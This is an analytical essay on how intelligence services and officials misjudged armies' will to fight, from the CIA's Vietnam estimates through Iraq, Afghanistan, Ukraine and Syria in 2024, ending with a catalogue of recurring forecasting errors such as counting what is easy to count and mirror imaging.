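The CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (26 August 1966) assessed North Vietnam and the Viet Cong together, using counts of men and supplies as well as signs of morale. Analysts estimated that the Communists had lost 80,000 to 90,000 men in the South in 1965, including deserters and prisoners, and would lose 105,000 to 120,000 in 1966. They expected that the Viet Cong could not replace their losses in 1967, but thought North Vietnam could almost certainly fill the gap. After almost 18 months of American bombing, the North's transport system was working better than when the raids began.

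The analysts also thought that morale among Communist forces in the South had declined since mid-1965, though not enough anywhere to affect how units fought. They used morale evidence more carefully than Gouré had, because they distinguished falling morale from failing performance. Their assessment led the CIA to forecast that none of the strains it could identify would compel the Communists to alter their strategy substantially before the spring of 1967, eight to nine months away. That forecast proved correct.

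A second, conditional forecast was less accurate. The CIA expected the Communists to reconsider their strategy by late spring 1967 if the pressure continued and events gave them no encouragement. It listed three alternatives: inviting massive Chinese intervention, withdrawing some troops, or negotiating, which it thought the most likely. Hanoi did rethink its strategy in 1967, but chose the Tet offensive. The CIA had left out the possibility that the Communists would try for a decisive blow because it considered only what they might do if they judged that their present course was failing.

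The CIA also misread the will of its own country. It thought that Hanoi almost certainly overestimated American opposition to the war and was drawing "invalid parallels" with France, which had tired of its war in Indochina. Opposition may have been weak in August 1966, but Hanoi's comparison proved to be the better guide to the next few years. After Tet, Washington authorised no further increase in troop levels, and it withdrew its last combat troops before the spring of 1972.

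Other CIA estimates were more guarded about will. *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* judged that the Communists could sustain a war of attrition for at least another year, but said that whether Hanoi would do so also depended on political and international considerations it had not examined. *Alternative Interpretations of Hanoi's Intentions* (1968), written less than two weeks before Tet, said that evidence supported several conflicting hypotheses and could prove none of them. Both statements were honest, but neither gave policymakers a probability.

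RAND's *Returning to the Human Fundamentals of War* judges the CIA's analyses of North and South Vietnamese will from 1954 to 1974 to have been "often accurate but essentially ignored". Ford reached a similar verdict on their accuracy in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, though he was a former CIA officer writing for the agency and so not a neutral judge. In *Unpopular Pessimism*, he writes that doubts within the agency came mainly from the analysts who wrote finished estimates, while some officers in the operational branches shared the White House's optimism.

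The CIA's record also includes a bad forecast that policymakers accepted. In 1965 McNamara endorsed a CIA assessment that Hanoi would probably change its strategy, at least for a time, if it was under damaging attack and had no hope of winning early or outlasting the Americans. Mueller cites this as evidence against the claim that intelligence reports of the time were always pessimistic. A defender of the CIA could reply that these conditions were never all met, because Hanoi always hoped to outlast the Americans.

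RAND suggests that the pessimistic estimates had so little effect because, without an agreed definition or model of will to fight, the CIA's judgements seemed subjective, though RAND was promoting a model of its own. The historian Robert Brigham, who reviewed Elliott's book, argues instead that McNamara and McNaughton shared the pessimism but saw no alternative to escalation. Brigham's account fits the evidence better. Rowen and McNaughton had concluded by early 1965 that they might be on the losing side, and a clearer definition of will would not have helped them decide what to do.

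### The search for a breaking point

Officials' forecasts were less confident than their later reputation suggests. At the end of 1965 McNamara put the chance of success by early 1967 at 50%. McNaughton had earlier given the same odds for success by 1968. Each forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, the score for guessing with no information. In his 1965 timetable, Westmoreland seemed to promise the enemy's defeat by the end of 1967, although he later disputed that reading.

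All these forecasts assumed that enough punishment would eventually make the Communists give up. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during the escalation, admitted in 1971 that he had "underestimated the resistance and the determination of the North Vietnamese". Mueller argued that the assumption was wrong but reasonable, and used the history of other wars to show why:

- The official American count of Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765. Mueller thought this much too high and settled on 500,000 to 600,000.
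- He put the population behind the Communists at about 20 million, which included the North and part of the South. Battle deaths therefore came to 2.5–3% of the population.
- In a catalogue of 100 international wars since 1816, very few countries had lost even 2%. Most of those that had were fighting for their existence in the world wars. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing 1.4%.

North Vietnam could have stopped fighting in the South and kept its own state. An official in 1965 who looked at earlier wars would therefore have had reason to expect it to stop well before its losses grew as high as they did.

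This base-rate argument depends heavily on which cases are comparable. The catalogue excluded civil wars such as the American one, in which roughly 260,000 Confederate soldiers died out of a population of about nine million, or nearly 3%. In a reply published with Mueller's article, the political scientist Richard Betts made the related objection that Hanoi saw the South as part of its own country, so its interest in unification may have been close to absolute. The United States had a much smaller stake. If Betts is right, Vietnamese losses that would have been extraordinary in a war over someone else's territory were less so in a war over who would govern the country.

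The breaking point may have been impossible to find. Mueller thought it might have been only slightly higher, at losses of 4% or 5% of the population, or near extermination. Some American commanders believed that the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972 had reached it. Admiral Ulysses Sharp cited an American prisoner who had seen his guards cower with "ashen" faces during the raids. But fear during an air raid is weak evidence of what a government will do afterwards, and North Vietnam had recovered from earlier escalations.

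South Vietnam broke instead. Betts describes an army that was built to rely on American-style firepower, ran short of ammunition and spare parts when Congress cut aid, and then turned a planned retreat into a rout. The speed of the collapse in 1975 seems to have surprised the Communists too, who had probably expected a much harder fight. They had fought this army for two decades and still could not predict when it would give way.

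### Iraq, 1991 and 2003

After Vietnam, American forecasters had good reason not to underestimate an enemy again. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, two years after the end of its long and bloody war with Iran, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. American commanders believed they faced about 540,000 Iraqi troops. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution estimated that a war would cause between about 3,000 and 16,000 American casualties, and others estimated more.

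The ground war in February 1991 lasted 100 hours. Iraqi soldiers surrendered in large groups, and the coalition took more than 80,000 prisoners. About 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded, so Epstein's lowest estimate was about five times too high.

Much of the error came from assuming that the Iraqi divisions analysts had identified were close to full strength. The House Armed Services Committee's *Defense for a New Era* (1992) concluded that the divisions actually had about 362,000 men when the bombing began. It estimated that 153,000 of them deserted during the air campaign and 26,000 were killed or injured, leaving about 183,000 to face the ground attack. These figures are rough because they rest partly on what prisoners said about their units, but they suggest that Iraq lost far more men to desertion than to bombs.

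Bombing seems to have broken the Iraqi army's morale in Kuwait, though it had failed to break the Germans or the North Vietnamese. One plausible reason is that the Iraqi soldiers were holding conquered land for a ruler many of them feared, and could walk home. But low morale does not fully explain the lopsided result. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle noted that some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood and fought but inflicted hardly any losses. He argued that the result was so lopsided because advanced American equipment was combined with Iraqi tactical mistakes. An analyst who had judged the Guard's will correctly could still have got the casualties wrong.

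The Iraqi army's collapse in the 1991 Gulf War did not bring down the government. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that they had come to expect defeat to break Saddam Hussein's hold on power. Saddam instead crushed uprisings in the south and north within weeks and ruled for another 12 years. Washington had overrated the Iraqi army's will and underrated the regime's.

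Remembering the surrenders of 1991, American planners expected whole Iraqi units to capitulate under their own officers in the 2003 invasion. Aircraft dropped leaflets explaining how to park vehicles and signal that a unit would not fight. On 21 March American officials announced that the commander of Iraq's 51st Division had surrendered, but he soon denied it on Al Jazeera. Most soldiers in the regular army took off their uniforms and went home without fighting hard or surrendering, and the coalition took far fewer prisoners than in 1991.

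The planners were right that most of the army would not fight for Saddam, but they expected units to surrender, and many of the men went home instead. This undercut the plan of Jay Garner, who led the first reconstruction office and had hoped to put surrendered units to work rebuilding the country. When his replacement, Paul Bremer, formally disbanded the army in May 2003, he argued that it had already dissolved itself. Thousands of trained men were at home, many still with access to weapons.

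The fiercest resistance came from irregulars, above all the Fedayeen Saddam, a pro-regime militia that attacked supply convoys in southern towns the Americans had expected to pass through easily. A week into the war William Wallace, the general commanding the US Army's advance on Baghdad, told reporters that this enemy was somewhat different from the one in his war games. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had warned that remnants of the regime might wage guerrilla war after an invasion, but the planners did not build their campaign around that possibility.

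### Mosul and Ramadi

The United States spent years rebuilding the Iraqi army, then withdrew its troops in 2011. In June 2014 a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters took Mosul, Iraq's second city, after most of the defenders fled. Michael Flynn, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had told Congress in February that the group would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year. He was right about the attack, but the intelligence agencies had not forecast that the defenders would flee.

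In September 2014 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, admitted to the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius that US intelligence agencies had underestimated the Islamic State and overestimated the Iraqi army. He compared the error to Vietnam, where they had underestimated the Communists and overestimated the South Vietnamese. The comparison is fair to officials such as Rusk, but less fair to the CIA analysts who wrote in 1966 that the Saigon government would probably stand no chance against the Viet Cong without help.

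Washington had overestimated the size of Iraq's forces as well as their will to fight. Reuters reported in October 2014 that Mosul had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police on paper but at best 10,000 in reality. Weeks later Haider al-Abadi, the new prime minister, announced that an inquiry had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers" in the army, men who drew pay without serving. South Vietnamese commanders had been suspected of keeping dead men on their rolls to collect their pay. Inflated rolls had also made Iraq's army look stronger than it was in 1991, when it was an enemy rather than an ally. In both Iraqi cases, an analyst could have corrected part of the error by counting the men present, without measuring morale.

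In May 2015 Iraqi forces also abandoned Ramadi, a provincial capital west of Baghdad. The defense secretary, Ash Carter, said that they "just showed no will to fight", although they vastly outnumbered their opponents, the Washington Examiner reported. Abadi replied that Carter had received wrong information. The defenders had contested the city for more than a year before they withdrew under a wave of huge vehicle bombs. Carter had also inferred the lack of will from the retreat itself, and the same inference could be made after any defeat, so it does not help to forecast one. Iraqi forces retook most of Ramadi by the end of the year and Mosul in 2017, with American air support, so their willingness to fight had not been fixed.

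### Forecasts and outcomes

RAND has published a chart of ten wars, from Verdun in 1916 to Yemen, in which misjudging a side's will to fight had serious consequences. In eight of them, forecasters underrated the side that fought on. In the other two, American partners (the Iraqi army and the Yemeni government) proved weaker than expected. Because RAND chose cases in which the forecasts had failed, the chart cannot show how often such forecasts fail, or that governments nearly always underrate their enemies and overrate their friends. It also omits the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Americans overrated their enemy. Its only forecast for Vietnam is that the North would break in 1967, though the CIA had made no such prediction.

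The table covers successes and failures from Vietnam to Mosul. "Too low" means the forecaster expected less will to fight than the group showed.

| Group and date | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong, 1964 | Donnell and colleagues: morale generally rising | Insurgents fought on for years | None |
| Viet Cong, 1965 | Gouré: vulnerable to air power | Tet offensive in 1968 | Too low |
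| North Vietnam, 1965 | Westmoreland: apparently beaten by the end of 1967 | North Vietnam won in 1975 | Too low |
| North Vietnam, 1966 | CIA: no forced change of strategy for eight to nine months | Strategy held for that period | None |
| Iraqi army, 1991 | Thousands of American casualties | Mass desertion and surrender | Too high |
| Iraqi government, 1991 | Bush and Scowcroft: defeat would break Saddam's hold | Saddam ruled until 2003 | Too low |
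| Iraqi army, 2003 | Whole units would surrender | Most soldiers went home | Right about weakness, wrong about its form |
| Iraqi irregulars, 2003 | Little resistance in the southern towns | Attacks on convoys, then an insurgency | Too low |
| Iraqi army, 2014 | Able to hold the north | Flight from Mosul | Too high |

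## Why were Afghanistan, Ukraine and Syria misjudged?

In 2015, a year after Iraqi troops fled Mosul, parts of the Afghan army, which the United States had also built, failed. The Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since the war began, and the army's 215th Corps collapsed in the southern province of Helmand. NATO had ended its combat mission only months earlier. President Obama sent back special forces and aircraft and postponed the American withdrawal.

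Joseph Dunford, who commanded the international force, told senators in 2014 that the Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once the coalition left. "The only debate is the pace of that deterioration," he said. In 2021 most American forecasters also expected the Afghan forces to deteriorate, but they badly misjudged how fast it would happen.

### Afghanistan, 2021

On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops and contractors would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. In July he called it "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country, according to the Washington Examiner's *Botched assessment of Ukraine's will to fight mirrors Afghan intel failures*. Official estimates were more pessimistic but still lagged behind events.

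| Date in 2021 | Estimate | Time until Kabul fell |
|---|---|---|
| April | The government will struggle if the coalition withdraws support | Four months |
| June | The government could collapse as soon as six months after the withdrawal | About two months |
| 11 August | The Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 | Four days |

The August estimate came from an American defence official who spoke to Reuters (2021). A day later Martinez and Finnegan (2021), in *US military analysis says Kabul could fall to Taliban in 90 days*, gave 30 to 60 days for the city's isolation. It is unclear when the 90 days began. Reuters seems to have counted from the day of the report, which would put the fall of Kabul in early November. DW, in *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'*, counted from the departure of the last American troops, which would put it in late November. Either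 way, the forecasters expected the Taliban to slow down. The Taliban had taken eight provincial capitals in six days, and at that rate they would have held all 34 by the end of August.

The Taliban's advance sped up in August 2021. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that 33 of the 34 provinces fell within ten days from 6 August. By the time the Taliban reached Kabul and President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The 215th Corps, which had collapsed in 2015, fought on for two more days until ordered to stop. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nobody had seen anything to suggest a collapse in 11 days.

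There were signs that Afghan forces would be weak without American support. American aircraft flew 7,423 strikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade, and Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces were regaining territory at the time. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, and the United States cut back its strikes. In May 2021 it began to remove the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft on site. The Afghan air force was not expected to sustain itself before 2030, yet the army relied on it for supplies because trucks could not deliver them quickly enough. Units ran short of ammunition, food and water.

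The withdrawal also hurt morale directly. Soldiers had believed the American presence protected them from heavy losses and made their government pay them. Sami Sadat, the general who commanded the 215th Corps, said that after the 2020 agreement the average soldier switched to "survival mode" and became open to deals. In May 2021 the Taliban overran six bases in Baghlan province, where at least 200 soldiers surrendered. Another 26 bases and outposts in four other provinces surrendered after private negotiations, according to village elders and officials. Each surrender gave the next garrison less reason to hold out. This threshold cascade made the date of collapse especially hard to forecast.

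Washington also overcounted the Afghan forces. In August Biden cited a military of some 300,000, and the Washington Examiner quoted him comparing it with about 75,000 Taliban. But the 300,000 included police, and the payroll system could not keep out fictitious records. Task & Purpose notes that Afghanistan, like Iraq, had "ghost soldiers" on its rolls. The official measures of the forces' quality were little better. During the American surge that began in 2009, the Pentagon changed its method of assessing Afghan units five times, and the highest rating any unit achieved was "independent with advisors".

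SIGAR lists many causes of the collapse, including corruption and Ghani's habit of replacing commanders with loyalists. Its interim report called the American decision to withdraw the "single most important factor", VOA reported. That verdict relies partly on accounts from Afghan officials and officers, who had good reason to blame Washington. The Pentagon and State Department refused to let the investigators interview their staff. But the evidence from strike counts and the contractors' departure does not depend on what interviewees remember.

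These facts make it hard to blame the collapse on a failure of will alone. A soldier who surrenders an outpost after running out of ammunition may have been willing to fight a month earlier. Analysts could have made a better forecast without measuring his will to fight, by asking how long an isolated garrison could last without air resupply. They would still have had to guess how quickly the surrenders would spread.

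### Kyiv in three days

Six months after Kabul fell, American agencies correctly forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they were much less accurate about what would happen next. In early February 2022, Milley told members of Congress in a closed briefing that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, according to a Fox News report that the Washington Examiner repeated. Senator Angus King recalled hearing that the city would fall in three or four days and the war would last two weeks. Russia gave up its attack on Kyiv in late March.

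Washington had judged the Kremlin's intentions correctly but missed the weakness of the Russian army. Kyiv made almost the reverse mistake. In mid-February 2022, Ukraine's services sent agents into Russia to watch military units. *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (Miller and Belton, 2023) reports that one team found dozens of parked tanks with no crews nearby. Others saw stranded vehicles and soldiers who had traded fuel for alcohol, many of them drunk. These were accurate signs of poor discipline, but some of President Volodymyr Zelensky's advisers took them as evidence that Russia was not planning a full-scale war.

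### What Moscow expected

Russia's leaders also expected a quick victory. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, spied on Ukraine as well, and had expanded its Ukraine unit from 30 officers in 2019 to as many as 160. Its officers told informants in Kyiv to leave the city and hand over their house keys so that Russian personnel could use the homes after the expected takeover. According to Ukrainian officials, at least two groups of pro-Russian politicians were waiting to form a government.

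The FSB had polls to consult. In RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, two analysts at the British defence institute describe surveys that the FSB's Ukraine unit commissioned in February 2022. They found that:

- 67% of Ukrainians distrusted the presidency, and only 8% trusted political parties.
- 68% trusted the army.
- 40% said they would not defend Ukraine, and about half of that group would "adapt and survive" in a war.
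- 51% thought that the army could repel an invasion.

Another poll, taken in late January by a firm close to the FSB, found 48% ready to defend the country. The firm's April 2021 poll found that 84% would see a further Russian advance as an occupation and 2% as a liberation.

These numbers do not support the view that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. Ukrainian officials told Miller and Belton that 48% meant millions of people were willing to take up arms, although the FSB may have read the same figure as showing that most people were not. The officials' reading was better, because an army needs only a small share of the population. By May 2022 Ukraine had about 700,000 people under arms, roughly 2% of its adults. Even if the poll had overstated the number of willing fighters many times over, Ukraine could still have had enough for a strong defence.

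The polls could also mislead because, as RUSI points out, a survey records opinion at one moment and an invasion can change it. People who distrusted Zelensky in early February were judging a peacetime politician dealing with an energy crisis. After the invasion, they could also judge him on his decision to stay in Kyiv. On the second day of the war, one Ukrainian security official hesitated before phoning his subordinates because he feared they had changed sides. He was stunned when they answered and carried out his orders.

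It is unclear whether the Kremlin received accurate summaries of these surveys. Western and Ukrainian officials say the FSB kept sending optimistic reports. Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician close to President Vladimir Putin, was among those who assured Moscow that Zelensky was weak and his government would collapse. Much of this account comes from documents and intercepts supplied by Ukraine's security services, which benefit from making their Russian rivals look foolish, although Western officials confirmed key details.

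Like the FSB, outside experts misjudged Ukraine. As the invasion began, RUSI's analysts described Ukrainians' confidence in their army as "worryingly divergent" from the judgement of military professionals. The 51% of respondents who thought the army could repel an invasion were closer to the truth about Kyiv than the professionals were.

### The effect on arms deliveries

The forecast of a quick Ukrainian defeat mattered because governments were deciding what military aid to send. Cohen and O'Brien (2024) argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that pessimism limited military aid before the invasion and delayed advanced weapons afterwards. For years, some analysts had opposed arming Ukraine because they thought a war would end before the weapons could make a difference. A month before the invasion, Foreign Policy ran an article headlined "The West's Weapons Won't Make Any Difference to Ukraine".

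Senators on both sides made similar complaints. Tom Cotton, a Republican, told intelligence chiefs in March 2022 that leaders might have withheld weapons from Ukraine because they expected the Russians to capture the weapons within hours. King, an independent who votes with the Democrats, thought a better forecast would have allowed the United States to help sooner. The forecast that Ukraine would lose could have made its defeat more likely, as with the Soviet Union in 1941.

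However, the forecasts were only one reason for the delay. Officials also feared that Russia might escalate, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and that fear would have remained even if they had expected Kyiv to hold. Despite the pessimism, Britain flew in about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January 2022, and the accurate warning of an invasion helped make the case for sending them. No one has shown how many more weapons Ukraine would have received, or how much sooner, if the forecasts had been better.

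### Bad analysis or a bad Russian plan?

The military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien blame analysts for the misjudgement of Ukraine. They reviewed 181 publications from 26 think tanks, along with 19 newspapers and magazines, and held three workshops with some of the experts involved. According to the political scientist Peter Rutland's summary of their findings in The National Interest, *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), ten to twenty experts in Washington produced most of the analysis. These experts studied the Russian army and had done no serious research on the Ukrainian one, although it had been fighting since 2014. Because journalists kept returning to the same experts, agreement among them looked like independent confirmation.

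The historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien, lists eight mistaken assumptions behind the forecasts. One was that published totals of soldiers and weapons showed the balance of forces. On paper Russia had about 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, but it had massed only about 175,000 near the border, fewer than Ukraine's whole active force. Strachan adds that in Britain, reports from the trainers working with Ukraine's army were filed separately and never reached the people making strategic assessments.

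Strachan says that Russia never had a local advantage of three to one, but later estimates put its advantage north of Kyiv at about 12 to one in the first days, because Ukraine had expected the main attack in the east. If those estimates are right, Russia had enough troops there and failed for other reasons, which strengthens his broader point that counting troops is a poor guide.

Military analysts had begun defending themselves long before the report appeared. In *Strange Debacle*, Dougherty (2022) argues that the forecasts wrongly assumed Russia would follow its own doctrine. Instead, Russia attacked on several fronts without a single overall commander and sent small units forward without artillery or infantry support. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) distinguishes lasting weaknesses in the Russian army from problems specific to this invasion, which it traces to Moscow's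 false assumptions about Ukraine. On this view, a competently planned attack might have gone much better, so the analysts' opinion of the Russian army was less wrong than it looked.

Dougherty also explains why analysts gave little weight to morale. They can rarely judge it without first-hand knowledge, it changes during a war, and writing about it can slide into stereotypes about national character. He thinks it is safer to overestimate an enemy, which wastes resources, than to underestimate one, which can lead to disaster. That rule makes sense when the Pentagon is planning for a Russian attack on NATO, but it works badly when the question is whether to arm Ukraine, because overestimating Russia then becomes a reason not to send weapons.

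Cohen and O'Brien anticipated this defence. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts often excuse failed predictions by blaming some accident that stopped the expected outcome. Blaming Putin's bad plan could be such an excuse, since the plan was hardly an accident. Russian commanders sent unsupported columns towards Kyiv partly because they expected little resistance, so Ukraine's will to fight was part of what made the plan bad.

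The analysts could fairly defend a conditional forecast that Kyiv would fall if Russia attacked competently. Few of them stated that condition at the time, and Dougherty himself now recommends making such assumptions explicit. Russia's later campaign is a partial test. After concentrating on the east with more artillery, Russia captured the rest of the Luhansk region by July 2022 but not the rest of Donetsk. By then its army had suffered heavy losses and Ukraine had more Western weapons, so the campaign cannot show what a better plan would have achieved in February.

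Others doubt that anyone could have done much better. Bettina Renz, a specialist on the Russian military, thinks it unrealistic to expect accurate forecasts of how a war will unfold, though she faults the West for treating Putin as a master strategist after he seized Crimea in 2014. The political scientist Paul Poast argues that wars are generally hard to predict and that Ukraine was no exception. If Renz and Poast are right, analysts had good reason to be less certain. Cohen and O'Brien found the analysts' certainty as remarkable as their error.

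A base rate might have tempered that certainty. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80% of them, according to The National Interest. But that rate would have been little help in forecasting Kyiv's first week. American forces captured Kabul in 2001 and Baghdad in 2003 within weeks, and those wars went badly only later.

Rutland notes that critics accuse Cohen and O'Brien of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. He adds that Russia held 27% of Ukraine at its furthest advance and still held 18% in October 2024. Those gains make the Russian army look less hopeless than it did in March 2022, but the forecast that it would win in days was still wrong.

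### The hearings and the review

Intelligence officials disagreed in public about what they had got wrong. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in March 2022, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said she thought her agencies "did well" in judging before the invasion that Putin was underestimating Ukrainian resistance, but less well in predicting the Russian army's problems. Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been, which he called "a bad assessment on my part."

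Officials may have expected a different kind of resistance, which would reconcile these statements. According to Strachan, many commentators thought that Kyiv would fall quickly and that Ukrainians would then wage a guerrilla war, as Afghans and Iraqis had against the Americans. Someone who expected this could predict both fierce resistance and a three-day battle for the capital. The pre-war assessments remain classified, so outsiders cannot check whether Haines's agencies reasoned this way.

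King pressed the point on 10 May at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2022). Berrier said that no intelligence assessment had ever said the Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. The agencies had judged their capacity, and he conceded that the result was "grossly wrong". King replied that no assessment had said they did have the will either. When Berrier insisted that the agencies had done a great job overall, King asked how he could say so after they had predicted that Kyiv would fall in three days.

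Berrier was right to distinguish will from capacity, but the distinction was a weak defence because any estimate of how long a city will hold assumes, even if only implicitly, something about whether its defenders will fight. He came closer to an explanation when he said that analysts had focused on the Russian forces. Haines told the same hearing that the United States probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian one. Yet Berrier said that even on the Russian side, outside observers had seen a decade of reforms and missed a "hollow force" with poor training and few experienced sergeants.

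At the hearing, Haines also said, correctly, that Putin was preparing for a long war. Berrier expected a stalemate to last "for a while", with neither side breaking through unless Russia mobilised. Cotton suggested that the more motivated army was more likely to break through. In September, before Putin announced a partial mobilisation, Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv. Cotton's reasoning looks better in hindsight, though Ukraine also succeeded because Russia had few troops in the area.

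Haines told King that the National Intelligence Council was reviewing how agencies assess will and capacity, and was considering different methods. James Clapper later described the working group conducting this review as having little success.

### Syria, 2024

Western governments had already misjudged President Bashar al-Assad's government once. In December 2011, nine months into Syria's uprising, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said that the Assad family had only weeks left in power. That month Frederic Hof, a State Department official, likened the regime to a "dead man walking". Assad lasted another 13 years, with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, Russian aircraft.

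By 2024 the usual view had reversed. The front lines had barely moved since a ceasefire in March 2020, and many diplomats and scholars described the war as frozen and Assad as its winner. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023. In July 2024 eight European Union countries, led by Italy, asked the bloc to reconsider its policy of isolating Assad. A minority, including Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute in Washington, warned that the war was unfinished and the Syrian state was decaying.

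On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled much of the north-western province of Idlib, attacked towards Aleppo with allied factions. They called the operation "Deterrence of Aggression", a name that suggested limited aims. They held most of Aleppo within three days and took Hama on 5 December, after several days of fighting. Rebels in the south then rose up and advanced on Damascus. Assad fled to Russia on 8 December, and the army command told its officers that his rule was over. Soldiers left uniforms and vehicles by the roadside, and about 2,000 crossed into Iraq.

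Syria's army had been understrength for years. It had lost perhaps half of its roughly 300,000 pre-war soldiers to death, desertion and emigration. Conscripts earned so little that many paid their officers to let them stay at home, so, as in Iraq and Afghanistan, units had fewer men than their rolls showed. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but it came far too late to matter.

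Assad's allies were also weaker. Russia was concentrating on Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders that autumn. This was all public before the offensive and gave good reason to think the Syrian army would struggle in a serious attack. But it was not enough to predict when an attack would come or whether Russia and Iran would rescue Assad again.

American officials saw the collapse coming only at the end. On 7 December some told reporters that the government could fall within days, and it fell the next morning. Iran had worked alongside the Syrian army for more than a decade, yet its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the army's inability to resist and the speed of events had been a surprise. He had an interest in blaming Syrian soldiers rather than Iran's decision not to save them. If he was sincere, though, even long and close contact with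 an ally's army had not enabled Iran to predict how its soldiers would behave once they believed no one was coming to help.

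## Which errors recur, and how does each arise?

Iran's forecasters in Syria, like Washington's in Mosul and Kabul, had spent years alongside the army whose collapse surprised them. Eight errors account for most of the misjudgements from the First World War to Syria, and a single forecast can contain several.

These errors share a cause that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He argued that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of the belief. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suits in the wrong colours, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Jervis did not think this habit was always irrational, since people would learn little if they dropped a well-supported theory whenever a fact didn't fit.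 But he thought people more often cling to a theory too long than abandon it too soon. Evidence about morale is nearly always ambiguous, so prior beliefs can strongly affect how people interpret it.

### 1. Counting what is easy to count

Intelligence services can count an adversary's tanks, but no instrument shows whether the crews will stay in them. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents on how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. She argues that intelligence services rely on an adversary's weapons to judge its intentions because they track weapons continuously, build up expertise in them and can present the totals in a way that looks scientific.

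Yarhi-Milo studied intentions, not morale, and did not ask whose judgements were right. She also concedes that the services' behaviour in the Carter case fits a simpler theory, that a growing arsenal is evidence of hostile aims. This defence of judging an adversary by its arsenal is much weaker when the question is morale.

Forecasts of the 2022 war in Ukraine are the clearest case of analysts relying on force counts and neglecting morale. In a foreword reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Hew Strachan attributes this to a habit of starting from *The Military Balance*, an annual count of every country's forces. He says its figures are useful, but their exactness draws attention away from will and morale. One prewar comparison gave Russia 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160, yet Russian air power achieved much less than analysts had expected.

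Counting is useful, since an accurate count of the soldiers present in Mosul would have improved that forecast, but forecasters should also write beside each number what it assumes about people. For a brigade, that means stating how many of its soldiers are present and how many would probably stay if the enemy cut them off. If nobody knows one of these figures, the estimate should visibly leave that figure blank.

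### 2. Mirror imaging and stereotypes

Mirror imaging means assuming that the other side reasons and values things as one's own side does. Several European intelligence services did this in the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders. A Western service had collated Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. The Europeans pointed out that even 10% meant about four million people, far more than the Russian force could handle. They were right to expect trouble for the invaders, but many of them concluded that Vladimir Putin would not invade, in effect assuming that he had the same information they did. Piotr Krawczyk, who then led Poland's foreign intelligence agency, said his service had assumed that Russian agencies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his troops.

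Stereotypes produce the opposite mistake by treating the other side as a fixed type. American officials in 1945 believed that the Japanese would all fight to the last man. Cohen and O'Brien say that many specialists on the Russian army had tacitly accepted the Russian view that Ukrainian nationhood was unreal. Jervis says that people generally see other governments as more united and disciplined than those governments are, which makes it easier to assign a whole country one character.

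To counter both mistakes, analysts can write down what the other leader believes and who informs him before asking what a sensible person would do in his place. Jervis also recommended assigning devil's advocates to argue for an unpopular reading of the evidence. He thought they would argue better if they believed the reading and had a stake in it.

### 3. Repeating the last lesson

Jervis wrote that people who remember the past "are condemned to make the opposite mistakes," reversing the philosopher George Santayana's saying about those who forget it. Recent and damaging events come to mind first, especially for officials who lived through them, and the comparison often comes before any careful analysis. Even people whose earlier judgement proved right can make this error. Anthony Eden left the British government over its policy towards the dictators in the 1930s, and events vindicated him.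 Jervis thought this probably made Eden readier to see other opponents, such as Egypt's president Nasser, as new Hitlers.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the clearest example of the error, because planners counted on Iraqi troops surrendering en masse as they had in 1991. There is less evidence for the popular claim that Afghanistan distorted the forecasts for Ukraine. The Washington Examiner suggests that analysts were wary of backing an underdog after the fall of Kabul. That is plausible, but it is an inference about their state of mind.

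Officials can also carry over a lesson from an earlier war about whom to believe. In the months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a European foreign minister who had trusted the American case for war in Iraq told the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, "I'm old enough to remember 2003."

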